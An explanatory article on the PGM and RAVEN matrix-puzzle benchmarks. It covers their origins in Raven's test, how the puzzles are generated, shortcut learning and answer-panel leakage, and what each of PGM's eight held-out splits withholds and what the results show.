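# The PGM and RAVEN benchmarks: how they test abstract reasoning in neural networks and what their held-out splits show

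## Matrix puzzles and what a train-test split can show

PGM and RAVEN are two large collections of computer-generated visual puzzles for testing abstract reasoning in neural networks. A team at the AI company DeepMind published PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices) in 2018, and RAVEN followed in 2019. Both copy the format of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test devised by the psychologist John Raven in the 1930s. Each item is a matrix puzzle, a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. The solver must choose the missing image from a set of candidates, usually eight. The eight images in the grid are called context panels, and the candidates are called answer panels.

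Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, describe an easy example. Every panel holds a geometric figure with some lines. The top and middle rows each have a diamond, a triangle and a square. The bottom row has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing panel needs a square. Each row also has one panel with dark lines, one with striped lines and one with clear lines, and the bottom row lacks the dark ones. The lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row and oblique in the bottom row. The answer is therefore a square with dark oblique lines, and only one answer panel shows that. Two of the wrong panels satisfy only the rule about figures, and another satisfies only the rule about textures, so a solver who has found just one of these two rules will see a wrong panel that fits it.

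People seem to work in roughly this way. Carpenter and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 students who talked aloud as they solved such puzzles. The students found the rules one at a time, often glancing back and forth between neighbouring panels. Puzzles with more rules were harder, and the number of rules, not counting those that hold something constant, accounted for 57% of the variance in error rates between puzzles.

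### What Raven wanted to measure

According to Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Raven developed the first version of the test while working with the geneticist Lionel Penrose on the hereditary and environmental causes of intellectual disability. The participants were parents and children in homes, schools and noisy workplaces, and some could not read, so Raven needed a test that was short, wordless and more or less self-explanatory.

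The theory behind it came from Charles Spearman, Raven's teacher, who had noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*, with two components. Reproductive ability is the capacity to absorb and recall what one has learned, and Raven wrote a vocabulary test to measure it. Eductive ability is the capacity to make sense of confusing material by finding the relations in it, and Raven designed the matrices to measure that. Scores on the matrices correlate strongly with scores on other complex reasoning tests, which is the main evidence that the matrices measure a general ability.

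The person giving the test shows the test-taker which answer to the first practice item is correct but never explains why. Yang and Kunda regard withholding the explanation as essential to the test's validity, because the test is meant to measure how well people work out what sort of pattern to look for. Carpenter and colleagues likewise describe the ability being tested as dealing with novelty without much help from schooling or previous experience.

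### From a list of rules to a puzzle generator

Raven drew each puzzle by hand and left no formal account of the rules. Carpenter and colleagues analyzed the advanced version of the test, which is meant for adults of higher ability, and found that five types of rule covered nearly all of its puzzles.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A value stays the same, but changes from row to row | The direction of the lines in the puzzle above |
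| Quantitative pairwise progression | A value goes up or down from each panel to the next | One black square, then two, then three |
| Figure addition or subtraction | Adding or subtracting the figures in two panels gives the third | Two half-figures join to make a whole |
| Distribution of three values | Three values appear once each | Diamond, triangle, square |
| Distribution of two values | Two panels have a value and the third has none | A vertical line in two panels out of three |

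Sometimes more than one rule on the list describes the same pattern. An arrow that points to twelve o'clock, then four, then eight could be a distribution of three values, or a progression in which the arrow turns by 120 degrees each time. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), who introduced PGM in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, point out that with enough ingenuity one can justify any of the answer panels. In practice, the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification. In a computer-generated puzzle, however, the right answer is the panel that fits the rules the program used.

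The program that PGM's designers drew on most heavily came from two computer scientists at the University of California, Davis. In 2015 Wang and Su, in *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices*, restated Carpenter's informal rules in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Let *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ be objects in the three panels of a row, let α be an attribute such as size, and let τ(*o*, α) be the value of that attribute for object *o*. A rule is then a condition *P* that every row must satisfy:

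*P*(τ(*o*₁, α), τ(*o*₂, α), τ(*o*₃, α))

Wang and Su allow three forms of *P*. In a unary relation, each panel determines the next, so the values run *x*, *f*(*x*), *g*(*f*(*x*)). If *f* and *g* are the same step, they form a progression. In a binary relation, two panels jointly determine the third, *z* = *f*(*x*, *y*), where *f* is one of the logical operations AND, OR and XOR. Under XOR, the third panel contains whatever appears in exactly one of the other two. In a ternary relation, the three values make up a fixed set, in any order, as the diamond, triangle and square do. To build a puzzle, the program picks one or more relations, picks an attribute for each, and fills in values that satisfy them. It may then add irrelevant variation as a distraction, as long as this creates no further pattern.

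The answer panels must be designed as carefully as the grid. Wang and Su require that exactly one panel satisfy all the rules, and that anyone who overlooks a rule be left with at least two possible answers. Their program meets both conditions by making each wrong answer from a copy of the right one, changing the attribute that one of the rules governs. For a puzzle with three rules, it makes three altered copies per rule and discards two of the nine at random, leaving seven wrong answers.

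To test whether the generated puzzles resembled the real ones, Wang and Su gave 24 volunteers from their university 30 of each. Error rates on the two sets were statistically equivalent, but the sample was small and the standard of equivalence was loose for the hardest puzzles, allowing a gap of up to 24 percentage points for those with three rules. The program took under four milliseconds per puzzle on average. Wang and Su wanted to produce practice material for people, but this speed also makes it feasible to train a neural network on matrix puzzles, which takes far more than the few dozen items in one of Raven's booklets.

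### Training sets, test sets and shortcuts

A neural network learns from a training set, which here consists of puzzles with their correct answers. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors on these puzzles. Since the network might simply memorise them, researchers hold back other puzzles in two sets. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the network and decide when to stop training, and the test set to obtain the score they report. Barrett and colleagues followed this routine for PGM.

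Researchers usually make the three sets by randomly dividing one pool of examples. The test puzzles are then new to the network but come from the same generator with the same settings, which makes the test in-distribution. A good score rules out mere memorisation of individual puzzles but doesn't show what the network has learned instead.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes. Rules based on shape, position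 or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the original test. No in-distribution test can distinguish these rules, however many pictures it contains, because they all give the same answers on such pictures.

A rule like this, which succeeds on the dataset without the ability the test is meant to measure, is called a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut more formally as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training example and has a shorter description. A learning method that favours simple rules therefore tends to prefer shortcuts. To expose a shortcut, researchers need an out-of-distribution test, whose examples differ systematically from those in training.

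Suppose that a set of matrix puzzles includes progressions in number, size and colour in both the training set and the test set. A network could learn a separate rule for each attribute and score as well as a network that had learned a single general notion of progression. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, make this criticism of the collections that preceded PGM, where the test puzzles were built much like the training puzzles, so the scores might be misleading.

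Barrett and colleagues propose a way to test whether a network has learned an abstract notion. For example, "monotonically increasing" can apply to the number, size or colour intensity of shapes. They suggest training the network on puzzles in which only number or size increases, then testing it on puzzles in which only colour intensity does. A habit tied to counting or measuring shapes would not help on the test, so success would be evidence that the network had learned something more abstract. A puzzle generator makes the experiment possible because its operators know which rule governs which attribute in every puzzle and can withhold any combination from training. A fixed division of this kind is called a split, and whatever it withholds from training is held out.

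Failure on such a split is harder to interpret than success, because nothing in the training puzzles indicates that growing in number and growing darker are instances of one idea. Geirhos and colleagues likewise say of their stars and moons that the network could not possibly have inferred from its training data that shape was the intended rule. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, a DeepMind blog post with the same title as the paper, Santoro, Barrett and colleagues (2018) suggest that human test-takers already know about progressions from watching plants grow or following a bank balance. The DeepMind team could not give a network that experience, so they measured transfer from one set of puzzles to another instead. Barrett and colleagues also concede that there is no single, objective way in which a model ought to generalise. Each split therefore reflects its designers'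 decision about which differences between puzzles should not matter.

### Practice, in people and in networks

Barrett and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that, even for people, too much preparation can invalidate a matrix test, because test-takers learn tricks specific to the test and no longer need to reason in a general way. Yang and Kunda report that Raven's puzzles had become so well known by the 1990s that test publishers were concerned about coaching and memorised answers, and parallel versions with new items came out in 1998.

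*The Role of Rule Knowledge in Inductive Reasoning* (Lösche, 2016), a dissertation on experiments with German secondary-school pupils, gives some idea of the size of the effect. One group watched a video of under seven minutes that taught five rules adapted from Carpenter's list, while the other received ordinary instructions. Both groups then attempted 26 of Raven's advanced puzzles, which Lösche had selected so that the five rules would suffice. In the first experiment, with 644 pupils, the taught group solved 11.9 puzzles on average and the other group 9.6. A later experiment with 393 pupils found almost the same advantage, but taught pupils who could not recall any of the rules did no better than the untaught group. The experiment in between showed no reliable difference across its whole sample, and an advantage of about 1.5 puzzles only after Lösche had matched the two groups on working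 memory. It seems more plausible that the video left pupils with less to discover than that it improved their reasoning in general.

A network gets far more practice than a coached child. It trains only on the test's own kind of puzzle, with over a million marked examples in the case of PGM, and Barrett and colleagues stress that networks have a striking capacity to memorise and to exploit superficial statistical cues. If a few minutes of coaching can add two puzzles to a child's score, a network's score on puzzles from the generator that made its training puzzles is rather weak evidence of how it would cope with novelty, which is what Raven's test was meant to measure.

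### Answering without the question

Some shortcuts do not require the grid. Puzzles in both PGM and RAVEN have eight answer panels, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. A model that receives only the answer panels should do no better, since the context panels contain the question. Researchers train such a context-blind model to check the dataset. If it beats chance, the answer panels themselves contain clues to the correct answer.

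Wang and Su's method of making wrong answers can let a solver find the right one without looking at the grid. In a puzzle with three rules, each of the seven wrong answers is a copy of the right one with one attribute changed, and at most three of them change the same attribute. So at least five of the eight answer panels have the correct value for any given attribute. A solver could then pick the panel that has the most common value of every attribute.

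Barrett and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on PGM using only the answer panels. It reached 22.4%, about ten points above chance, which indicates a limited leak. On RAVEN, according to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, a context-blind model came close to a perfect score.

The check is still commonly used for multiple-choice tests. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) examined six video-understanding benchmarks and found that models beat chance by 6 to 28 percentage points on all of them without the video. However, *BenchMarker* (2026) notes that a model may succeed from the choices alone by inferring the question, which is itself a kind of reasoning. This defence is weak for matrix puzzles. The answer panels may reveal which attributes the rules govern, because those attributes differ between candidates, but the value that completes the bottom row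 depends on the context panels.

A blind score at chance (12.5% for these matrix puzzles) is not conclusive either, because the answer panels may still contain clues that a more capable network would find. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 four-option questions from Ukrainian judicial examinations and removed those that the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4% blind, below the chance level of 25%, while GPT-5.6, a stronger model not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. The gap may be narrower for matrix puzzles, because geometric shapes lack the meaning that a model may recognise in legal options from elsewhere.

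## How PGM puzzles are generated

PGM's generator, like Wang and Su's program, starts from an abstract description of a puzzle and turns it into pictures only at the end. Barrett and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Pick one to four rules at random, each with an attribute for it to govern.
2. Choose values for those attributes that obey the rules.
3. Fill in the remaining attributes without creating any further rule.
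4. Draw the panels.

The first step produces a set of triples, written [rule, object, attribute]. For instance, [progression, shape, colour] means that the colour of the shapes follows a progression. Barrett and colleagues call a puzzle's set of triples its structure. Many puzzles can share a structure, because the second step may choose different values each time. In their blog post, they point out that a small set of underlying factors can yield an enormous number of unique puzzles.

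The generator also picks a direction for each triple, so that its rule runs either along the rows or down the columns, according to *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (Yang, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022). In RAVEN, every rule runs along the rows.

### Objects, rules and attributes

PGM has two kinds of object, shapes and lines. Shapes are small closed figures, such as circles and stars, and each occupies one cell of a three-by-three grid inside the panel. Lines are larger drawings centred in the panel, behind any shapes. They include straight lines and the outlines of a diamond and a circle. A panel may contain shapes, lines, both or neither, and no rule connects the two kinds.

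Five rules can govern these objects. In a progression, the value rises from each panel to the next. Barrett and colleagues let the values rise by random amounts, while *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022), which presents a solver with the rules built in, describes a rise of exactly one step. If the bottom row begins with the second and third of ten sizes, the missing panel must have the fourth size under the one-step version. It could have any larger size under the looser version, so the solver needs the answer panels to determine which.

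XOR, OR and AND, which Wang and Su's program also used, operate on sets of values. If the first panel contains squares and triangles and the second contains only triangles, the third contains only squares under XOR, both shapes under OR, and only triangles under AND. A single row does not always identify the rule, because XOR and OR give the same result when the first two panels have no value in common.

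Under consistent union, every row contains the same values, in any order. This is essentially the rule that Carpenter and colleagues called distribution of three values. PGM has no counterpart to their rule for values that stay constant in a row, because an attribute that never changes has no rule in PGM.

The rules apply to five attributes: size, colour (a shade of grey), type, position and number. Shapes can vary in all five and lines only in colour and type, so there are seven combinations of object and attribute. The appendix to Barrett and colleagues' paper lists the values and permitted rules for each combination.

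| Attribute | Possible values | Permitted rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape size | Ten sizes | All five | Small, medium, then large circles (progression) |
| Shape colour | Ten shades of grey | All five | White, grey and black shapes in every row, in any order (consistent union) |
| Shape type | Circle, triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon, octagon, star | All five | Squares and stars, then stars, then squares (XOR) |
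| Shape position | Nine cells | XOR, OR, AND | Shapes along the top of the grid, then down its left side, then only in the top left cell (AND) |
| Shape number | Zero to nine | Progression, consistent union | Two, three, then four shapes (progression) |
| Line colour | Ten shades of grey | All five | Pale, medium, then dark lines (progression) |
| Line type | Vertical, horizontal, two diagonals, diamond, circle | XOR, OR, AND, consistent union | A vertical line, then a vertical and a horizontal, then both again (OR) |

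The designers wanted to combine every rule with every attribute but found some combinations problematic. Line type cannot follow a progression, presumably because a vertical line, a diamond and a circle have no natural order. The set operations cannot apply to number because each panel has only one number of shapes, which leaves nothing to combine. Even some of the permitted combinations are strange. Barrett and colleagues concede that people who had learned to apply XOR to colours might be unsure what it means for the sizes of a group of objects.

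### The counts of 29, 400 and 20

Three of PGM's held-out splits divide the possible triples, the pairs of triples, and the pairs of attributes, respectively, between training and test. The number of items in each list can be calculated from the table.

Shapes allow 20 triples, with five each for size, colour and type, three for position and two for number. Lines allow nine more, with five for colour and four for type, bringing the total to 29.

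The 29 triples form 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs. The designers do not combine number and position in a structure, because the number of shapes in a panel equals the number of occupied cells, so a rule for one constrains the other. Two triples concern number and three concern position, so this excludes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs and leaves 400.

The seven rows of the table give 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs of attributes. Removing the pair of number and position leaves 20.

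The last two counts are slightly inconsistent. The 400 pairs of triples include 50 that apply two different rules to the same attribute, such as a progression and a consistent union on the number of shapes, but the 20 pairs of attributes include only pairs of different attributes. Some of the 50 are certainly possible. For example, if every row contains two, three and four shapes, in that order, the number of shapes follows both rules. But such a puzzle is less demanding than one with rules on two attributes, since either rule alone leads to the answer.

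With at most one rule per attribute, the same method of counting gives 10,754 possible structures, about three quarters of which have four triples. Most of the actual puzzles are much simpler. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give an average of 1.37 rules per puzzle, which implies that at least 63% have only one. (The average can't apply to the splits in which every puzzle has two or more.) *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* reports around 314,000 training puzzles whose only rule concerns lines, or about 35,000 for each of the nine line triples. A network therefore trains on far more examples of each of these triples on its own than any human test-taker could see.

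### A puzzle with two triples

An example structure consists of [progression, shape, number] and [XOR, line, type]. Barrett and colleagues print a sample puzzle with this structure, but the values below are new. In this example, the progression runs along the rows and the XOR runs down the columns.

For the progression, the generator picks three increasing numbers for each row, such as 1, 2, 3 for the top row, 4, 5, 6 for the middle row and 2, 3, 4 for the bottom row. For the XOR, it picks the line types in the top two panels of each column, and these determine those in the bottom panel. Finally, it sets everything that the triples leave open. Here all the shapes are squares of one size and one shade, and all the lines are black. The squares' positions can't stay the same because the number of squares changes, so the generator places them without any pattern.

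| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 square; vertical and horizontal lines | 2 squares; diamond | 3 squares; vertical line and circle |
| **Middle** | 4 squares; horizontal line | 5 squares; diamond and horizontal line | 6 squares; circle and diamond |
| **Bottom** | 2 squares; vertical line | 3 squares; horizontal line | *Missing: 4 squares; vertical line and diamond* |

The solver sees the first eight panels. The bottom row has two squares and then three, and the count rises by one from panel to panel in the rows above, so the missing panel needs four. The lines follow a pattern down the columns, not along the rows. A line appears in the third panel of a column only if it appears in exactly one of the two panels above. In the left column, the horizontal line is in both upper panels and drops out, while the vertical line is in only one and stays. In the middle column,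 the diamond drops out and the horizontal line stays. In the right column, the circle is in both upper panels and drops out, so the missing panel needs the vertical line and the diamond.

An answer panel with four squares over a circle would satisfy the progression but not the XOR, since AND would give the circle. A panel with three squares over a vertical line and a diamond would satisfy the XOR but not the progression. A solver must use both triples to reject both panels.

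### Distracting attributes

In the example, attributes without a rule stay the same where possible. PGM also has a distracting setting, in which the generator varies these attributes at random, as Wang and Su's program could. The squares might become a mixture of stars, circles and hexagons in various sizes and shades. The correct answer would still have four shapes over a vertical line and a diamond, but the solver would have to work out that the shapes' type, size and shade are irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues note that Raven's harder puzzles often contain such random variation.

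In *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, Jahrens and Martinetz (2020) show a PGM puzzle with a single triple, [AND, shape, position]. In each row, the third panel has a shape only in the cells occupied in both of the other panels. The rule is simple, but the types and colours of the shapes and the lines in the background also vary, and none of this variation helps to find the answer.

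Barrett and colleagues designed the Wild Relation Network (WReN) for these puzzles, and it did better than the other networks they tested. It scored 62.6% on test puzzles with distracting attributes and 78.3% on puzzles without them, a reduction in errors of about two fifths. Finding the relevant attributes was evidently a good part of the difficulty, but not all of it, since the network still got more than a fifth of the puzzles without distracting attributes wrong.

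Yang and Kunda report that distracting attributes also made the puzzles from Wang and Su's program much harder for human participants. Even a solver that has the rules built in must decide which attributes to ignore. For PGM, the solver in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* has an added small network that predicts which attributes follow a rule. This network was trained on the generator's record of the rules.

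Networks can learn to ignore distracting attributes, at least when the test puzzles resemble the training puzzles. By 2020 Jahrens and Martinetz had reached 98.0% on an in-distribution test that included them, without giving their network any information about the rules.

### The published dataset

DeepMind released PGM as eight splits, each with 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles, for a total of over 11 million. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists each split at 36 to 42 gibibytes, with panels of 160 by 160 pixels. Małkiński and Mańdziuk say the dataset's size is often an obstacle to testing several models. Smaller images reduce this problem. Barrett and colleagues used panels of 80 by 80 pixels, and Jahrens and Martinetz found that shrinking panels to this size did not harm their networks' performance.

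Each puzzle comes with the correct answer and a code for its triples. The code for one triple has twelve binary digits: two for the kind of object, five for the attribute and five for the rule. In [progression, shape, number], the digits for "shape", "number" and "progression" are 1 and the other nine are 0. To train networks to name the rules, Barrett and colleagues merged the codes of all the triples in a puzzle into one string, with a 1 wherever any code had a 1. The merged string no longer shows which rule belongs to which attribute. A progression on size with an XOR on colour, for example, gives the same string as an XOR on size with a progression on colour. The codes also omit the direction of each rule.

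DeepMind did not release the generator, as Yang and colleagues noted in 2022, so their account of it relies on the PGM paper and on inspection of the puzzles. To withhold something that the eight splits do not, other researchers can filter the published puzzles, but if filtering is not enough, they have to write a new generator. Details such as how far a progression may rise from one panel to the next are also hard to settle without the original code.

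## What each of the eight PGM splits withholds

All eight PGM splits have the same numbers of puzzles, but they differ in what their training puzzles leave out. Barrett and colleagues made one ordinary split, called neutral, and seven held-out ones, which they do not claim cover every kind of generalisation. In the held-out splits, the validation puzzles follow the same restrictions as the training puzzles, and only the test puzzles contain the withheld material. The validation score therefore measures a network's accuracy on familiar material, and the drop from validation to test roughly measures how much accuracy it loses on the new material.

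The table includes the names from TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, some of which are easy to confuse.

| Split | Catalogue name | Training puzzles | Every test puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | neutral | Any triples and values | Any triples and values |
| Interpolation | interpolation | Even-numbered sizes and colours | Odd-numbered sizes and colours, with a rule on at least one of these attributes |
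| Extrapolation | extrapolation | Lower half of the sizes and colours | Upper half of the sizes and colours, with a rule on at least one of these attributes |
| Held-out pairs of triples | attr.rel.pairs | 360 of the 400 pairs of triples | At least one of the other 40 pairs |
| Held-out attribute pairs | attrs.pairs | 16 of the 20 pairs of attributes | Rules on both attributes of one of the other four pairs |
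| Held-out triples | attr.rels | 22 of the 29 triples | At least one of the other seven |
| Held-out shape-colour | attrs.shape.color | No rule on the colour of shapes | At least one rule on the colour of shapes |
| Held-out line-type | attrs.line.type | No rule on the type of lines | At least one rule on the type of lines |

The test puzzles in the interpolation and extrapolation splits contain new values. In the two splits that withhold pairs, they contain new combinations of familiar triples. In the last three splits in the table, a rule applies to an attribute that it never applied to in training.

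The neutral split is an ordinary in-distribution test. Any of the 29 triples may occur in both training and test puzzles, and the only restriction is that no puzzle appears in both sets. A test puzzle might have rows of two, five and seven stars that appear in no training puzzle, but the network will have trained on many other puzzles with the structure [progression, shape, number]. A high score indicates that the network can apply practised rules to pictures it has not seen.

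### New values

The interpolation and extrapolation splits withhold some of the ten size values and ten colour values. Every puzzle in these splits has a rule on shape size, shape colour or line colour, so a network cannot avoid the new values by solving puzzles that have rules only on other attributes, such as the number of shapes.

Suppose the sizes run from 1 to 10. In the interpolation split, a training puzzle might have a row of circles with sizes 2, 4 and 8, and a test puzzle a row with sizes 3, 5 and 9. Success would indicate that the network can place an unfamiliar size among the familiar ones and apply its rules to it. The split's name is slightly inaccurate, because one odd-numbered value, here size 1, always lies just outside the training range.

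In the extrapolation split, a training row might have circles of sizes 1, 2 and 4, and a test row might have circles of sizes 6, 7 and 9. Every circle in the test row is larger than any that followed a rule in training. Success would indicate that the network had learned a progression as a relation between sizes that holds anywhere on the scale.

Sources disagree about which colours appear in training and which in the test. In their blog post, Barrett and colleagues give the example of dark objects in training and light ones in the test. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) instead describes lighter, smaller shapes in training and darker, bigger ones in the test. The blog post is probably right, since it comes from the designers and matches the usual convention for grey images, in which the lowest value is black.

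The restriction seems to cover every shape and line, including those whose size and colour follow no rule. If it covered only sizes and colours that follow a rule, large shapes could still appear in training as distractions. The PGM paper does not address this directly, but Barrett and colleagues remark that size and colour have half as many values in these training sets, which suggests the broader restriction.

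### New combinations of familiar triples

Every puzzle in the two splits that withhold pairs has at least two triples. In the split that withholds pairs of triples, the designers randomly assigned 360 of the 400 possible pairs to training and 40 to the test. The two triples in a held-out pair never appear together in a training puzzle, though each appears there with other triples.

For example, the held-out pairs might include [progression, shape, number] with [XOR, line, type], the structure of the worked example in the previous section. In training, the network would see each of these triples paired with about 25 others on average, but it would see the two together only in the test. Success would indicate that it can deal with each triple separately and combine the results, because it could not have memorised the whole structure in training.

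The split with held-out attribute pairs withholds broader combinations. It uses 16 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes for training and the other four for the test. For a held-out pair *a*₁ and *a*₂, the PGM paper describes both the training and the test structures as having triples on "*a*₁ and *a*₂". Read literally, the split would withhold nothing. TensorFlow's documentation has "*a*₁ or *a*₂" for training, which resolves the problem. Some training puzzles have a rule on *a*₁ and others have a rule on *a*₂, but only test puzzles have rules on both.

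If shape size and line type form a held-out pair, training omits every combination of the five rules for shape size with the four for line type, or 20 pairs of triples. An average pair of attributes accounts for 17.5 pairs of triples, so holding out four attribute pairs would remove about 70, compared with 40 in the split that holds out pairs of triples. That split also lets the network train on similar combinations. For example, it might train on a progression in size with an OR on line type before the test combines that progression with an XOR on line type. When the two attributes are held out as a pair, no training puzzle requires the network to track rules on both.

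In the training puzzles, line type never follows a rule when shape size does, so a network could learn to ignore the lines once it found a pattern in the sizes. This shortcut would not lower its accuracy in training or validation, but it would fail in the test. Success in the test would therefore indicate that the network checks each attribute for a rule regardless of what it has found on the others.

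Modest scores on these two splits may not show that a solver can combine rules, because a solver that finds only one of the two rules may still be able to reject some answer panels. If the familiar rule eliminates four of the eight panels, guessing among the rest gives 25% accuracy, twice the chance level. A representative draw of 40 held-out pairs would also include about five that put both rules on the same attribute, where either rule alone is enough to find the answer.

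### Rules on attributes they never governed

For the held-out triples split, Barrett and colleagues randomly picked seven of the 29 triples to withhold, on condition that each attribute appear exactly once among them. The paper lists only five attributes, but Yang and colleagues observe that the implementation treats shape type and line type as different attributes. If it also separates shape colour from line colour, there are seven attributes, and the split withholds one triple for each.

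If [progression, shape, size] is one of the seven withheld triples, the network trains on progressions in other attributes and on other rules for shape size, but first encounters a progression in shape size in the test. Success would indicate that it had learned the rule and the attribute separately and could combine them. Shape size still has four rules in training, but shape number has only two rules in total, so withholding one leaves one. If [progression, shape, number] is withheld, every rule on number in the training set is a consistent union, and training does little to make the network detect any other rule there.

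The split is almost certainly milder than an example in Barrett and colleagues' blog post, where progressions govern only the colour of lines in training. If one triple per attribute is held out at random, the training set very likely still contains progressions on at least two attributes, which gives the network some evidence that the rule is not tied to a single attribute.

The remaining two splits each withhold every rule on one attribute. The training set for held-out shape-colour lacks all five triples for the colour of shapes. A network might train on lines that darken from panel to panel and then have to detect the same pattern in shapes during the test. The training set for held-out line-type, which the designers added for comparison, lacks all four triples for the type of lines. A network could learn XOR from shape types in training but would have to apply it to line types, such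 as vertical lines and diamonds, in the test. Success on either split would indicate that a network can find a rule in an attribute that never helped it answer during training.

The shape-colour training set still contains shapes, and their colour may vary as a distraction. The network therefore gets a lot of evidence that the colour of a shape never matters, which prepares it worse than no evidence would. Barrett and colleagues argue that a person who can solve puzzles with an XOR on line colour should find an XOR on shape colour just as manageable. That seems right for someone new to the puzzles, but it is less obvious for someone who has just worked through a long series in which the colour of shapes was always irrelevant.

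*Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters* (2021), which presents a network made of reusable modules, omits these two splits from its experiments because it considers them mainly a test of visual feature extraction, whereas its subject is the recombination of known parts. This view is plausible, since training strengthens the features that help a network answer. The layers that process the image may therefore pass on little information about an attribute that never helps, leaving later layers unable to reason about it. But the paper reports no experiment showing that this is where networks fail. Małkiński and Mańdziuk later built ten splits for the RAVEN family around withheld attributes, inspired by PGM.

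### Failures of perception and failures of reasoning

A similar doubt applies to the extrapolation split. A network might have learned progressions but be unable to tell the new sizes and shades apart. Barrett and colleagues suggest this explanation for the poor extrapolation of their own network, WReN. The interpolation and extrapolation tests use the same rules and attributes, but WReN did far better on interpolation, so it may have had trouble distinguishing values outside its training range.

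Size was hard for WReN even when every value was familiar. On neutral puzzles with a single triple, it solved 80.1% of those about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those about their size. People may have trouble with the finer differences too. The designers reduced the ten sizes and ten shades to four clearly distinct values of each in the 18 sample puzzles they printed.

The comparison with interpolation is not conclusive, however, because a network could do well on interpolation without having learned a general rule. Size 5 looks much like sizes 4 and 6, so a network that had memorised which familiar sizes go together might treat it as one of those and often be right. It would have little to memorise, since the five sizes in the training set allow only ten increasing sequences of three, compared with 120 for all ten sizes. Such a network would fail at extrapolation because it had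 no general rule to extend, even if it perceived the new shapes clearly.

The interpolation and extrapolation splits also differ in how small a difference a network must detect. Both training sets have five sizes and five shades, but the even-numbered sizes used for interpolation are at least two steps apart, while neighbouring sizes in the lower half of the range, used for extrapolation, are one step apart. This may be why WReN's validation score was 79.0% for interpolation and 69.3% for extrapolation.

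In *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether such failures come from the way a network encodes images. They used simpler puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", with seven possible answers. Each image showed one green square, and the squares in a puzzle differed in brightness, size or position. The networks trained on small, dim squares near the top left of the range of positions. The test squares came from five other regions, each with larger and brighter squares further towards the bottom right.

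The researchers added a step that rescales the network's encoding of the images within each puzzle. If *z* is the value of one feature for one image, the step replaces it with

*z*′ = (*z* − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the images in the puzzle. (The network then applies a further scaling and shift, which it learns.) For a feature that grows in proportion to size, sizes 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do sizes 6, 7 and 8. The step removes the absolute size and keeps the relation between the sizes.

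Without rescaling, accuracy fell from 94.8% in the training region to 23.9% in the nearest new region, where chance was about 14%. With rescaling, it was 77.0% in the nearest new region and 61.6% in the farthest. The part of the network that compared the images had the same design in both cases, so much of the original failure must have come from the encoding. This supports the suggestion about WReN only indirectly, since PGM's puzzles have more objects, more rules and distracting attributes. Rescaling also builds in the knowledge that only relative values matter, and a good part of the purpose of an extrapolation test is to find out whether a network has learned this.

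*Slot Abstractors* (2024) provides evidence from PGM itself. Its network has a separate vision module that divides each panel into objects. The researchers first trained this module to reconstruct images from the neutral split, which include all ten sizes and shades, then froze it while the rest of the network learned to solve puzzles. The network scored 91.6% on interpolation but only 39.3% on extrapolation. The next best extrapolation score in the paper's comparison was 29.0%, so prior exposure to the full range of sizes and shades may have helped.

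Training the vision module on the withheld values was clearly not enough, which counts against the simplest perceptual explanation, that the network fails because it has not trained on such shapes. A subtler perceptual explanation is still possible. The part of the network that does the reasoning trained only on the vision module's codes for the lower half of the values, and the codes for the upper half may have been as unfamiliar to it as the pictures would have been. It may therefore be hard to separate perceiving a value from reasoning about it in a network trained from examples. The vision module's training also means that 39.3% is not strictly a held-out score.

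For some of the held-out triples, the intended generalisation is not obvious even to a solver who sees everything clearly. A progression treats size as a quantity, whereas XOR treats each size as a label that is either present in a panel or absent. Under XOR, if the first panel has small and medium circles and the second has medium and large ones, the third must have small and large ones. The designers concede that people could be unsure about an XOR of sizes, and this difference may be why. Failure on [XOR, shape, size] is therefore weaker evidence of poor reasoning than failure on [progression, shape, size], but a single score for the split does not distinguish them.

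### Comparing scores across splits

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores on different splits. Each test set concentrates on whatever its split withholds, and some kinds of puzzle are harder than others even when they are familiar. For example, WReN scored higher on the interpolation test (64.4%) than on the neutral one (62.6%), even though the interpolation test used unfamiliar sizes and shades. This is probably because the interpolation puzzles are simpler, with five sizes and shades instead of ten.

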